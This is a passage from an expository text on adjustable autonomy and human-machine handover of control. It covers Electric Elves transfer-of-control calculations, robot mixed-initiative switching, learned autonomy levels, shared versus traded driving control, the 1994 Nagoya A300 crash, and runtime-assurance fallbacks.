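The time limit adds only 0.27 because it rarely takes effect. The person replies within four minutes about 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, the delay has reduced the value by 4, so the agent gets 6 − 4 = 2 by deciding at that point. Continuing to wait without a limit would yield an average of zero.

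How the loss from delay grows over time matters more than its size. If delay caused a steady loss of 1 per minute, the agent would compare a gain of 2 with a loss of 1 at every moment, so it should wait as long as necessary. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when the loss doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A single, final transfer can therefore be the best strategy, even in a team.

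The right limit also depends on how bad the agent's own decision might be. Suppose the agent is so likely to cancel an important meeting by mistake that its decision is worth −20 on average. The possible gain from a reply is now 30, so the same calculation gives a limit of 30 minutes. The Electric Elves' original five-minute limit has an expected value of 6.1 here, compared with 8.0 for waiting indefinitely. Five minutes is almost ideal when the agent's decision is worth 6, as before, but the researchers mistakenly used the same limit for both kinds of decision.

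### Buying time

An agent that can change the deadline has a third option besides waiting and deciding. Suppose that in the same example it can tell everyone to start four minutes later, and that the disruption carries a penalty of 1. Waiting then adds no further penalty until the new start time, after which the penalty grows as it originally did.

The agent shouldn't do this immediately, because a quick reply would make the postponement unnecessary. Holding off saves 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per minute on average, while the cost of waiting rises at 0.5*t* per minute. The two are equal at one minute. The best plan is to ask, postpone after one minute, and decide alone if there is still no answer after eight. Its expected value is 8.98, compared with 8.27 without a postponement:

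| When the agent postpones | Expected value |
|---|---|
| At once | 8.77 |
| After 1 minute | 8.98 |
| After 4 minutes | 8.44 |
| Never | 8.27 |

If the penalty for postponing the deadline is more than about 2.75, the agent does better to keep the original deadline. Postponing also helps little when the person answers almost at once or is unlikely to answer even with more time. Scerri and colleagues find that it helps most with people between these extremes.

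A postponement only works if the others hear about the new deadline, so that they can use the four minutes instead of just waiting. It is also a new commitment, so it belongs in the record of commitments that the next person to take over will need.

### What changed in the office

The researchers rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the chance that each action leads from one to another, and the reward for each. Software can then calculate the best action in every situation, taking later consequences into account. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed by the time, the user's location, any reply and any earlier delays. Each further postponement of the same meeting carried a larger penalty than the last, and a fourth was effectively forbidden.

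Location mattered because it affected how quickly people replied. On average, users took five minutes to answer a message on their workstation and an hour to answer one on a handheld computer. In the researchers' simplified model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user out of the building, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. No strategy was good in every situation, which explains why the fixed time limit had worked in some cases and failed badly in others.

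Friday also asked most often when moving a meeting would be moderately disruptive, because the user's judgement was most useful then. If moving it would cause little disruption, a mistake did little harm and Friday could decide alone. If moving it would be very disruptive, Friday could safely leave it where it was.

Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays by itself. It never repeated the four kinds of mistake, and its remaining errors were typically things like asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side. People also adapted to the software, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't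 decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

Users also wanted to overrule the calculation in advance. The researchers let them forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask them in particular situations. This is useful because a user may know they always answer when at their desk, long before the software has enough data to learn it.

The full model was not always necessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and conditions there hardly changed from week to week. Three lines of code, which waited for a human to decide and then decided themselves, closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full model. But when Scerri and colleagues generated random teams with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer in 70% of cases.

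### When both sides can take control

Friday planned the transfers, and its user mostly responded. If both parties can take control whenever they like, each can undo what the other has just done. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested this arrangement on a small wheeled robot that could navigate by itself or follow an operator's joypad. The operator could switch between these modes at any time, and so could a program that monitored the robot's progress.

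The program compared the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on the same map without unexpected obstacles. If the robot stayed too far below that speed, the program gave control to the other party. The first version used a single threshold and switched control so often in a pilot test that the researchers abandoned it. The second used graded categories of error and did not switch control while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably getting out of a tight space.

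In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. The researchers disturbed the robot's laser sensor in one area and gave the operators puzzles to solve in another, so that the robot and the operator each had a period of difficulty. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a university building, searching for stuffed toys that stood for living and dead disaster victims.

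| Experiment | Who could switch control | Average time | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 418.5 seconds | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Program only | 392.3 seconds | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374.2 seconds | 13.6 |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving throughout) | 366.3 seconds | – |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 seconds | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 seconds | 15.1 |

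In the simulation, people were fastest when either they or the program could switch, and they reported a lighter workload than when they did all the switching themselves. But the figures for operator-only switching came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the gain. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average. Its main benefit may have been to let operators concentrate on the puzzles, knowing that the robot would not stand idle for long.

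The advantage disappeared in the experiment with the real robot, which was a fairer comparison because each person tried all three arrangements and the researchers varied the order. Operators were significantly faster when they did their own switching than when they drove manually throughout. When the program could switch too, their average time was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

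Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. For example, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it while the program's goal was still the centre of the room. The program would measure a lack of progress and switch to autonomous navigation, and the operator, who had not finished, would switch back. On average, the program made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the operators made 11.7, compared with 9.1 when they had sole charge. Many operators said they generally trusted the program but sometimes found it intrusive.

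Runs with more switches by the program also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or slower drivers may have triggered the program more often, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The program had a short dwell time: after each change, it could not switch again for a couple of seconds. This did not prevent the conflicts, because they developed over longer periods. A longer dwell time would probably have made them less frequent without removing their cause, since the operator would still be heading for the sign while the program measured progress towards the middle of the room. It would also have delayed the program's help when an operator was too busy to drive.

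Chiou and colleagues suggest several better remedies. The program could try to infer when the operator has a new goal, and could explain why it is proposing a switch. The two could also negotiate, so that the operator could refuse to give up control halfway through a manoeuvre and the program could insist in a critical situation. Explanations are probably the easiest to add. A message such as "No progress towards the room's centre for ten seconds" would show the operator that the program had the wrong goal.

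### Learning when to ask

An agent could avoid some conflicts by learning which actions its user wants to control. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe an agent that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. They use four levels:

1. The human performs the action.
2. The agent asks for approval before it acts.
3. The agent acts while a human watches and can override it.
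4. The agent acts without supervision.

The agent learns from approvals, refusals and overrides how its user is likely to respond in similar situations. It then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, which includes the user's time. Suppose asking for approval carries a penalty of 1, being supervised carries 0.5, and an override adds 5. If we ignore what happens after a refusal, acting under supervision has a lower expected penalty than asking when the chance of an override is below 10%.

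Trying a new level of autonomy is risky because the agent has no experience with it. Basich and colleagues therefore use gated exploration, which requires the agent to get permission before it tries a level that its current rules don't allow. Without this requirement, the agent might try to cross a busy road alone before learning that it can't do so safely.

In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. At first it asked a human to approve 46% of its actions. After 150 trips it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised, left the rest to the human, and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 responses from the simulated person to learn this, most of them early on. The person gave these responses as part of the robot's ordinary work and did not have to train it separately.

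A second simulation, in which a self-driving car passes an obstacle, illustrates why the timing of a request matters. Before the car moves into the oncoming lane, it can stop and ask for approval. Once it is in that lane, waiting for an answer is dangerous, so the initial rules allow only human control or supervised autonomous driving. An agent that may need permission should ask while it can still wait safely, even if it would know more a few seconds later.

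Basich and colleagues use "competence" in an unusual sense, to mean the optimal level of autonomy given how the human actually responds. It therefore describes the person and agent together, and an agent that is good at a task has low competence if its user distrusts it. They acknowledge this, and also assume that people's responses are consistent and eventually stop changing. Giving an agent too much autonomy is more dangerous than giving it too little. If a busy user approves everything without looking, the agent gets the same evidence as it would from a careful user who checked each action and found nothing wrong.

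### A rule for reluctant operators

In the model by Banik and Hovakimyan, a person's lone attempt to take over costs *h*, succeeds with probability *p*, and saves Δ in expected future costs if it does. An agreed handover is certain to succeed but also costs the agent's side *a*. While the agent is in control, the possible savings are:

| Choice | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Leave the agent in control | 0 |
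| The human tries to take over alone | *p*Δ − *h* |
| Both agree to a handover | Δ − *h* − *a* |

The team should choose the largest. In Banik and Hovakimyan's test, *h* was 0.3 and *a* was 0.2. With an attentive operator whose *p* is 0.7, a lone override is best when Δ is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and above that, an agreed handover is best. If *p* is only 0.3, a lone override is never best, because an agreed handover becomes worthwhile when Δ reaches 0.5, well before an override would. A lone override is worth considering only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here.

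Returning control to the agent requires both parties to agree, so it is worthwhile only if the agent would save more than *h* + *a* = 0.5. Between the two thresholds, whoever has control keeps it. The switching costs therefore create a gap like the one that stops a thermostat from rapidly switching on and off, so a designer doesn't have to add one.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height. Its total cost averaged 40.5 over 1,000 runs, against 43.2 for human control throughout and 45.6 for the agent alone. That is 6% and 11% lower, although the paper's conclusion gives much larger reductions that don't match its results. A simpler rule that called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had an average cost of 55.3, higher than either the human or the agent alone. It switched less often than the better rule, 0.9 times per run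 compared with 1.8, so the problem was probably the timing of its switches.

This is useful evidence against switching control based on error alone, but weak evidence about people, because the "human" was a second automatic controller with a preset probability of intervening. The whole descent also lasted only three seconds, less than the average time drivers in Schwarz and colleagues' simulator needed to take over.

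Estimating *p* for a real operator would also be difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the person intervenes when the agent is in control and hasn't asked for help. But an operator may leave the agent alone because they aren't paying attention or because nothing is wrong. If a reliable agent runs for a month without an override, the estimate falls towards zero, even though the operator might have stepped in at once if something had gone wrong.

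### Where the calculations go wrong

All these methods depend on estimates, which are likely to be worst in the unusual situations where the agent most needs help. The waiting-time example assumes that a reply is equally likely in every minute, however long the silence has lasted. But silence is evidence that the user is away. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user is at their desk, replying at the usual 0.5 per minute, and a 20% chance that they are out and won't reply at all. After two minutes without an answer, the chance that they are at their desk has fallen to about 60%. Under these assumptions, the agent should give up after waiting about two and a quarter minutes instead of four.

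Knowing where the user is would make the estimate much better, so Friday tracked people's locations. But users felt they had less privacy when their agent monitored them and posted their whereabouts on the web. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy among the project's main lessons, along with adjustable autonomy and the social norms of offices. A simple "available" or "busy" setting would reveal less, but people forget to change it.

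An agent can also misjudge its own ability. If its decision is worth 6 but it estimates 9, it sees little to gain from asking and waits only one minute, which lowers the expected value from 8.27 to 7.39. An agent that overrates itself asks less, so it gets fewer of the answers that could correct it. Gated exploration partly guards against this because someone else must approve any increase in autonomy, but that person may overrate the agent too.

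The most common failure may be that several agents rely on the same person. Scerri and colleagues' model handles one decision at a time, and they warn that passing many decisions to a user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. Suppose one person can answer a question every two minutes on average, and new requests keep the queue at five. If they choose among the requests at random, each agent gets replies at 0.1 per minute instead of 0.5:

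| Strategy | Expected value at 0.5 replies per minute | Expected value at 0.1 replies per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ask, then decide after 4 minutes | 8.27 | 4.24 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 8.00 | −40.00 |

A four-minute limit was right when only one agent was asking, but with five agents it is worse than not asking at all. The best limit is now 48 seconds, which is worth only 0.16 more than deciding immediately. The agents could do better by sharing one queue, so that the person sees the most important decisions first and the agents make the minor ones themselves. Scerri and colleagues also suggest letting an agent act first and the user reverse the decision later, which would remove many requests from the queue if the actions are reversible.

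Overload can make answers worse as well as slower. If a hurried reply is worth 7 instead of 10, waiting for it gains only 1. An agent that measures only response times would favor a person who clicks "Approve" within two seconds, even if that person barely considered the decision.

These models also cover little of what happens after the person accepts control. Basich and colleagues leave the handover out of their model, and Banik and Hovakimyan reduce it to a fixed penalty. This hardly mattered for Friday, because the decision was complete once a user had answered "postpone it by 15 minutes". But a driver who accepts control at 70 miles per hour may need more than half a minute to steer normally again.

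## Can control be shared instead of switched?

A driver who takes half a minute to steer normally again might do better if the car kept helping during that time. In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time, so the person doesn't have to take over all of it at once. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contrasts this with traded control, in which the two take turns.

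A person and a machine can share control in two main ways. Software can blend their commands into one, or both can push on the same wheel or stick. Another alternative to switching is supervision, in which the machine stays in control throughout and the person changes its goals or settings.

### Blending two commands

The simplest blend is a weighted sum:

*u* = *w* · *u*ₕ + (1 − *w*) · *u*ₘ

Here *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and *w* is the human's share of control, from 0 to 1. To hand over gradually, software raises *w* from 0 to 1 over a few seconds.

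Blending would help the operator of the bridge drone. Suppose the autopilot is holding its 10-degree lean into the wind, the operator's stick is centred, and *w* rises steadily over four seconds. The lean fades instead of vanishing, so after two seconds the drone has drifted about 0.6 metres instead of more than three. The operator has more time to notice the drift and correct it, though they still get no information about the wind. If they do nothing, the drone will have drifted about 4.6 metres by the end of the fade.

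Software can also blend a person's commands with a robot's throughout a task. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes a common method for robots that people steer with a joystick. Software predicts the person's goal from their movements and gives the robot's command more weight when the prediction is more certain. This saves people time and effort, but it relies heavily on the prediction and the rule for setting the weight, and it often has no guarantee of stability.

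The main flaw of blending is that the average of two good commands can be a bad one. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid it, and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either command would work alone, but an equal blend steers straight into the obstacle.

Unequal weights don't necessarily help. In this example the blended command is 20*w* − 10 degrees to the left. If the car must turn at least 6 degrees to clear the obstacle, *w* has to be at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. During a steady four-second fade, *w* is between those values for 2.4 seconds. Blending is therefore safest when both parties follow the same plan and differ only in how strongly they steer. When they have chosen different sides of an obstacle, the software should pick one command.

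### Two parties on one wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The wheel's position still determines where the car goes, so the driver can feel the machine's steering and overrule it by pushing harder. Sensors can also measure the driver's push, which lets the software adjust its planned path.

Suppose the motor acts like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the machine's target angle with 0.2 newton-metres of torque for each degree of difference. If the target is 10 degrees right and the driver wants 10 degrees left, the driver has to hold 4 newton-metres, which is like holding up a two-kilogram weight at the rim of the wheel. If the spring is five times stiffer, the weight is ten kilograms. Guidance stiff enough to steer the car almost by itself is therefore hard to overrule when it is wrong, but guidance soft enough to overrule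 easily does little for a driver who isn't steering.

The driver's and machine's inputs can still cancel each other out, and the vehicle can hit the obstacle, but the driver feels the opposition in their hands and can push harder or give way. When software blends the commands instead, the stick may feel the same whether the machine is helping or opposing.

Sharing control could make a handover smoother. *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 people took back control from an automated car and avoided a stationary car in their lane. Each person did ten takeovers with an instant switch and ten with haptic shared control. Autonomous Vehicle International reports results that appear to come from this experiment. With shared control, drivers swerved less and kept a larger distance behind the stationary car, but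 they left less room beside it and did not react any faster.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of shared control, because the drivers who shared control returned to steering with lane-keeping support, while the others returned to fully manual steering. Some of the smoother driving may have come from that continuing support, and a driver who depends on it still has to cope when it stops.

### The debate over haptic shared control

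De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink wrote their paper as a debate, in which Abbink argues for haptic shared control whenever the driver is responsible for catching the automation's mistakes. Abbink expects drivers who feel the machine's steering all the time to learn its limits, keep their skills and notice failures sooner. They can also correct the machine without switching it off.

Abbink's best evidence is a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at such a bad moment is very rare. Its rarity affects the total number of crashes, but not the finding that a driver who is already steering can recover faster.

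De Winter argues for traded control and points out that sharing has only small benefits in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 kilometres per hour instead of 105.7. A car at the higher speed has about 15% more kinetic energy, and the added danger in a crash could easily outweigh a 1.3-centimetre improvement in lane position. Weakening the guidance at high speed prevented the increase in speed.

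Shared control can also make people dependent on it. Research on learning movements has found that physically guiding someone's hand doesn't help them learn and may hinder it. A driver who steers with guidance for years might therefore steer worse without it, even though their hands never left the wheel. Neither side of the debate has long-term evidence on whether drivers would lose more or less skill this way than by not steering at all.

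It can also be unclear who is in charge. When a driver closely follows the system's path, the guidance may be too faint to feel. A wheel that doesn't push back could mean that the driver and the system are steering the same way or that the system is off. Cars with this kind of assistance therefore still need status lights and warnings, which add to the driver's work.

De Winter's other argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the automation usually steered around a pedestrian, but in some trials the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would follow from 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them:

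| Arrangement | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| The machine steers alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

In an emergency, the machine does best alone because drivers who share the wheel can obstruct a correct manoeuvre. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate, since they act only in the last moment before a crash, when a person could not respond well. Both positions could be right, since a car might steer alone for a second in an emergency and share the wheel for the rest of the journey. Designers would have to make sure that a sudden change in torque didn't injure or confuse the driver.

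Petermeijer proposes choosing the form of control according to the surroundings. On a simple road, the car can warn the driver early, so trading control is safe and gives the driver a rest. Where the automation's limits are hard to predict, sharing control is better because the driver may have to correct the car immediately. In very complex traffic, the driver should steer alone. The proposal is sensible, but Petermeijer presents it as a hypothesis and notes that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel also pay attention to the road.

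### Pilot against autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered a lever that starts a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Engine thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its approach path.

According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the captain noticed the first officer's mistake and told him to correct it. But the first officer then engaged the autopilot, which also entered go-around mode. He pushed the control column forward to descend while the autopilot commanded a climb.

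The first officer's column moved the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tail, while the autopilot moved the horizontal stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of them. For about 30 seconds, the first officer and the autopilot each increased their correction against the other. The stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees to about 12.3 degrees nose-up, its limit. This resembled integrator windup, because the aircraft stayed below the autopilot's target path and the correction kept growing.

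As in the crash of Comair 3272, a correction masked how much trouble the aircraft was in, but here part of that correction was the pilot's own push on the column. The stabilizer's position indicators were between the pilots, outside their view when they looked ahead. The sound that warned of stabilizer movement did not work with the autopilot engaged in this way. The first officer tried to relieve the force on the column with a trim switch, but engaging the autopilot had disabled that too.

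The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. The aircraft was slow, so a protection system increased thrust to prevent a stall. The engines hung below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. When the captain took over, he did not know the stabilizer was at its limit and was surprised that he couldn't push the nose down. He then attempted a go-around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

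In most autopilot modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. In the landing and go-around modes, the same push let the pilot override the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept moving the stabilizer. Airbus had intended this override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. Its aircraft had been in three similar incidents since 1985. In 1993 it issued a modification that would have made a hard push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines postponed it.

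The Nagoya accident counts against the idea that people will understand a machine if they can feel it pushing back. It is not a fair test of haptic shared control as Abbink describes it, because the pilot and autopilot were moving different controls. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) found that the first officer kept pushing, as the captain had instructed, despite a "strong resistive force". He could tell from the force that something was opposing him, but not what it was or how to stop it. The commission also found that the crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the override, which supports de Winter's concern about confusion over who is in charge.

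The crash also doesn't show that a clean switch is always safer. If the first hard push had disconnected the autopilot, the stabilizer would probably not have reached its limit. But the captain took over after the conflict had used up most of the control he needed, and the commission listed that delay among the causes. It recommended changing how the autopilot disconnects, protecting against the two surfaces moving in opposite directions for long, and warning the crew directly when this happens.

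### How much control is left?

The Nagoya crew could follow their altitude and speed but had no simple indication of how much control they had used up. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, built two designs around this quantity, which they call capacity for maneuver. It is the range that an actuator, a device that moves a control surface, still has left before it reaches its limit. For a command *u* and a limit *u*ₘₐₓ, the remaining fraction is

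*c* = 1 − |*u*|/*u*ₘₐₓ

In the earlier example of a growing pull to the left, an autopilot pushing back with 15 of its 20 units has 25% of its capacity left. The aircraft is still flying straight, but a pilot who saw this number falling would know something was wrong.

In the takeover design, an alarm signals the person to take control when the capacity is changing unusually fast, meaning that the smoothed rate of change is at least three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. Control then passes completely to the person, so this is traded control with a better-timed alarm, although Eraslan and colleagues call it a shared control architecture.

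Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tested it on a laptop with a joystick. They had to keep a ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down. The autopilot did this at first. Then the simulated aircraft suddenly became slower to respond, with an added delay of 0.2 seconds, and a sound told the person to take over. The researchers compared three timings for the alarm:

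| When the alarm sounded | Tracking error over the flight | Increase in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, based on capacity | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

Lower numbers are better, and the autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478. The right-hand column is the researchers' measure of how bumpy the transfer was, which compares the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. With the late alarm, the autopilot was still in control, and flying poorly, for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault. That explains much of the 216, but not why waiting 1.1 seconds was smoother than not waiting. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that an immediate takeover may be unnecessary. However, overall tracking error did not differ significantly between those two timings, and in a second test, with a milder fault and only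 three participants, all three timings were about equally bumpy.

The participants also did not have to watch the capacity, because software calculated when to sound the alarm. They had a joystick ready and no other task, and they responded in about one second. Drivers doing a quiz in Schwarz and colleagues' simulator took about four times as long.

### Supervising without taking over

In the supervisory design, the autopilot flies throughout, and the person decides how much capacity it should keep in reserve. Eraslan and colleagues tested this with a simulated F-16 fighter. The autopilot treats the last 25% of each actuator's range as a buffer. If it calculates a command *u*ₐ above 75% of the limit, it reduces the command to

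*u* = (*u*ₐ + *μ* · 75%)/(1 + *μ*)

The person sets *μ* between 1 and 20 with a lever. If the autopilot calculates a command of 100%, a setting of 1 reduces it to 87.5% and a setting of 4 reduces it to 80%. A higher setting leaves more room to deal with the next fault, but the aircraft follows its intended altitude and speed less closely. The autopilot relaxes its own target to match, so it doesn't keep correcting for the difference.

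The formula also blends two commands, with *μ* setting the weights. But both commands point in the same direction, so they can't cancel out as the two drivers' commands did at the obstacle.

Ten people from the takeover experiment supervised the F-16 while its controls fell to 20% of their normal effectiveness and later to 15%. With their help, the aircraft followed its commands more closely and kept more capacity in reserve than under any of three autopilots working alone. Two of those autopilots failed to cope with the second fault.

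This result is promising, but the participants had a lot of help. The researchers had taught them a good setting for each single fault, and a sound and a coloured line on the screen signalled each fault and its severity. Software also gave the autopilot a rough estimate of the severity. A program with the same information might have set the lever just as well. One of the autopilots working alone used a fixed setting of 50, far above the range available to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower fixed setting would have been enough.

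Eraslan and colleagues did not compare supervision with takeover, and they call their results a first step. Supervision has the clear advantage that the person doesn't have to recover their steering skills within seconds. But the person must understand what the autopilot is trying to do, which the crew at Nagoya had lost track of.

### Agreeing on who should have control

In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan reject blending and allow only one party to control the system at a time. They treat each handover as a game, a mathematical model in which one party's best choice depends on what the other does. The approach comes from computer security research, where an attacker and a defender compete to seize the same resource. In the cooperative version, the human and the machine share the goal of minimising their total cost.

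The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party could reduce the cost by changing only its own strategy. It gives the same kind of thresholds as a later drone study by the same researchers, and *p* is again the chance that a human's lone attempt to take over succeeds.

In one example, the human removes 9% of the remaining error at each step and the machine removes 6%, but human control costs more. When *p* is 0.4, a human who starts in control should hand control to the machine, which then keeps it. When *p* is 0.7, a human who starts without control should take over. The human is equally skilled in both cases, so the controller who removes more error per step isn't always the one who should be in control.

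The paper also applies the model to a car on a road with a curve. Depending on the costs set in the model, either the machine or the human should drive for most of the route. The model is useful for studying who should have control, but because no people took part, it can't show that switching is safer than sharing.

The model is harder to solve when human and machine have different goals. Banik and Hovakimyan found a simpler form for this case, in which one function represents the interests of both. When the human is in control, this form works only if both gain or lose the same amount by passing control to the machine, though their interests can differ in other respects. This condition would not have held at Nagoya, because giving the autopilot control helped with a go-around but ruined a landing. The crew first needed to make sure that they and the autopilot were attempting the same manoeuvre.

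## What should an agent do when nobody is ready to take over?

Sometimes an agent has nobody to hand over to, for example because the driver is asleep, the operator's radio link has dropped, or everyone who could help is busy. If the agent cannot continue, it needs a fallback, which is an action it can take or a condition it can enter by itself until someone takes over.

An agent should start its fallback while it still can, because waiting for a person can use up the resources the fallback needs. Suppose the bridge drone needs four minutes of battery to fly home. If it hovers beside the pier until only three minutes are left, it has to come down nearby, possibly in the river. It should leave with four minutes left, plus a reserve for headwinds, whether or not the operator has answered.

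Stopping, the obvious fallback, isn't always possible or safe. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a car travelling at motorway speed keeps rolling if it just stops sending commands to its wheels and brakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers safeguards for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, treats a safe stop as something the controller has to work towards, "not merely suppressing the current action". Even a car that stops smoothly and under control can end up blocking a fire engine.

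### Staying where help is still useful

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, made this idea a requirement on every state an agent may enter. A semi-autonomous system can work alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to finish its task. It is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with help if necessary. It is at a dead end if it can no longer reach its goal even with a person's help. A Mars rover that has stopped to charge its battery and listen for instructions is in a live state, but one with a flat battery it can't recharge is at a dead end.

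The Curiosity rover and a robot vacuum cleaner plan as if no person could ever step in. They therefore can't tell whether they are still in a live state, although their designers may be able to. Other systems include human actions in their plans. For example, a vacuum cleaner could text its owner to ask to be carried upstairs and then wait. Zilberstein calls a system of this second kind strong if it always stays in a safe state, assuming that people respond eventually.

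A strong system has to cope with late replies and human mistakes. Zilberstein suggests that it should override actions that lead to dead ends and be able to idle in ways that give people more time. Its planner should first keep it in a live state and only then look for the most efficient route to the goal. Zilberstein hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover safety completely even if it doesn't yet reach the goal. For instance, the drone could have a route home from every point it might visit in the next minute, even if the rest of the inspection isn't planned yet.

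Whether a system is strong depends on what its designer assumes about people. If operators always answer within five minutes, a drone with ten spare minutes of battery can safely hover and wait. If they sometimes take an hour, the same drone running the same software is weak. The definition also doesn't cover harm the agent does while waiting, because a live state means only that the agent can still finish its task. A car that has stopped in front of an ambulance is in a live state even though it is doing harm.

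### Switching while the backup can still recover

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a fallback available when the main controller is too complicated to verify, as neural networks usually are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classic version called Simplex, which works like this:

1. The main controller runs the machine.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks whether a simpler, verified backup could still recover if it took over.
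3. The backup takes control before the answer becomes no.

The backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job. A car's backup might only be able to brake in a straight line. The safety argument depends on the monitor and backup, so in principle engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without redoing it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this does not hold under a widely used way of certifying these systems.

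The monitor can easily switch to the backup too late. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states, in which the system is within its limits, from recoverable states, from which the backup can return it to normal without leaving those limits. Some safe states are not recoverable, so the monitor must switch before the system reaches one.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary lorry. The backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. For speed *v*, delay *δ* and braking *a*, the distance the car needs is

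*d* = *vδ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 12.5 + 78.1 = 90.6 metres

At 70 metres, the car is still in a safe state because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. If the backup takes over at that point, the car will hit the lorry at about 46 kilometres per hour even though the backup works as designed. The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at about 93 metres, or a little earlier if the main controller might be accelerating.

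The same calculation shows how long the car can spend asking its driver for help. Suppose it first detects the lorry at 200 metres:

| Speed | Distance the backup needs | Time available for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 35.6 metres | 11.0 seconds |
| 90 km/h | 90.6 metres | 4.4 seconds |
| 126 km/h | 170.6 metres | 0.8 seconds |

Drivers in one simulator took 4.13 seconds on average to take over, so at 90 kilometres per hour a typical driver would barely respond in time. At 126 kilometres per hour, the car should brake first and tell the driver it is braking.

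These figures depend on the monitor's assumptions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 169 metres to stop instead of 91. A monitor still set for a dry road would switch at 91 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at about 64 kilometres per hour. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that developers report the longest delay, how much control the backup has and which sensors the system depends on.

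### Switching back and forth with a learned controller

A machine that repeatedly moves between a learned controller and a fallback can also become unstable in the way described earlier, even if both controllers are stable. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) gives an algorithm that prevents this in a system whose behaviour is unknown at first. The system must work through a series of operating modes and learns which mode comes next only after each switch. One possible application is moving a patient from one treatment to another.

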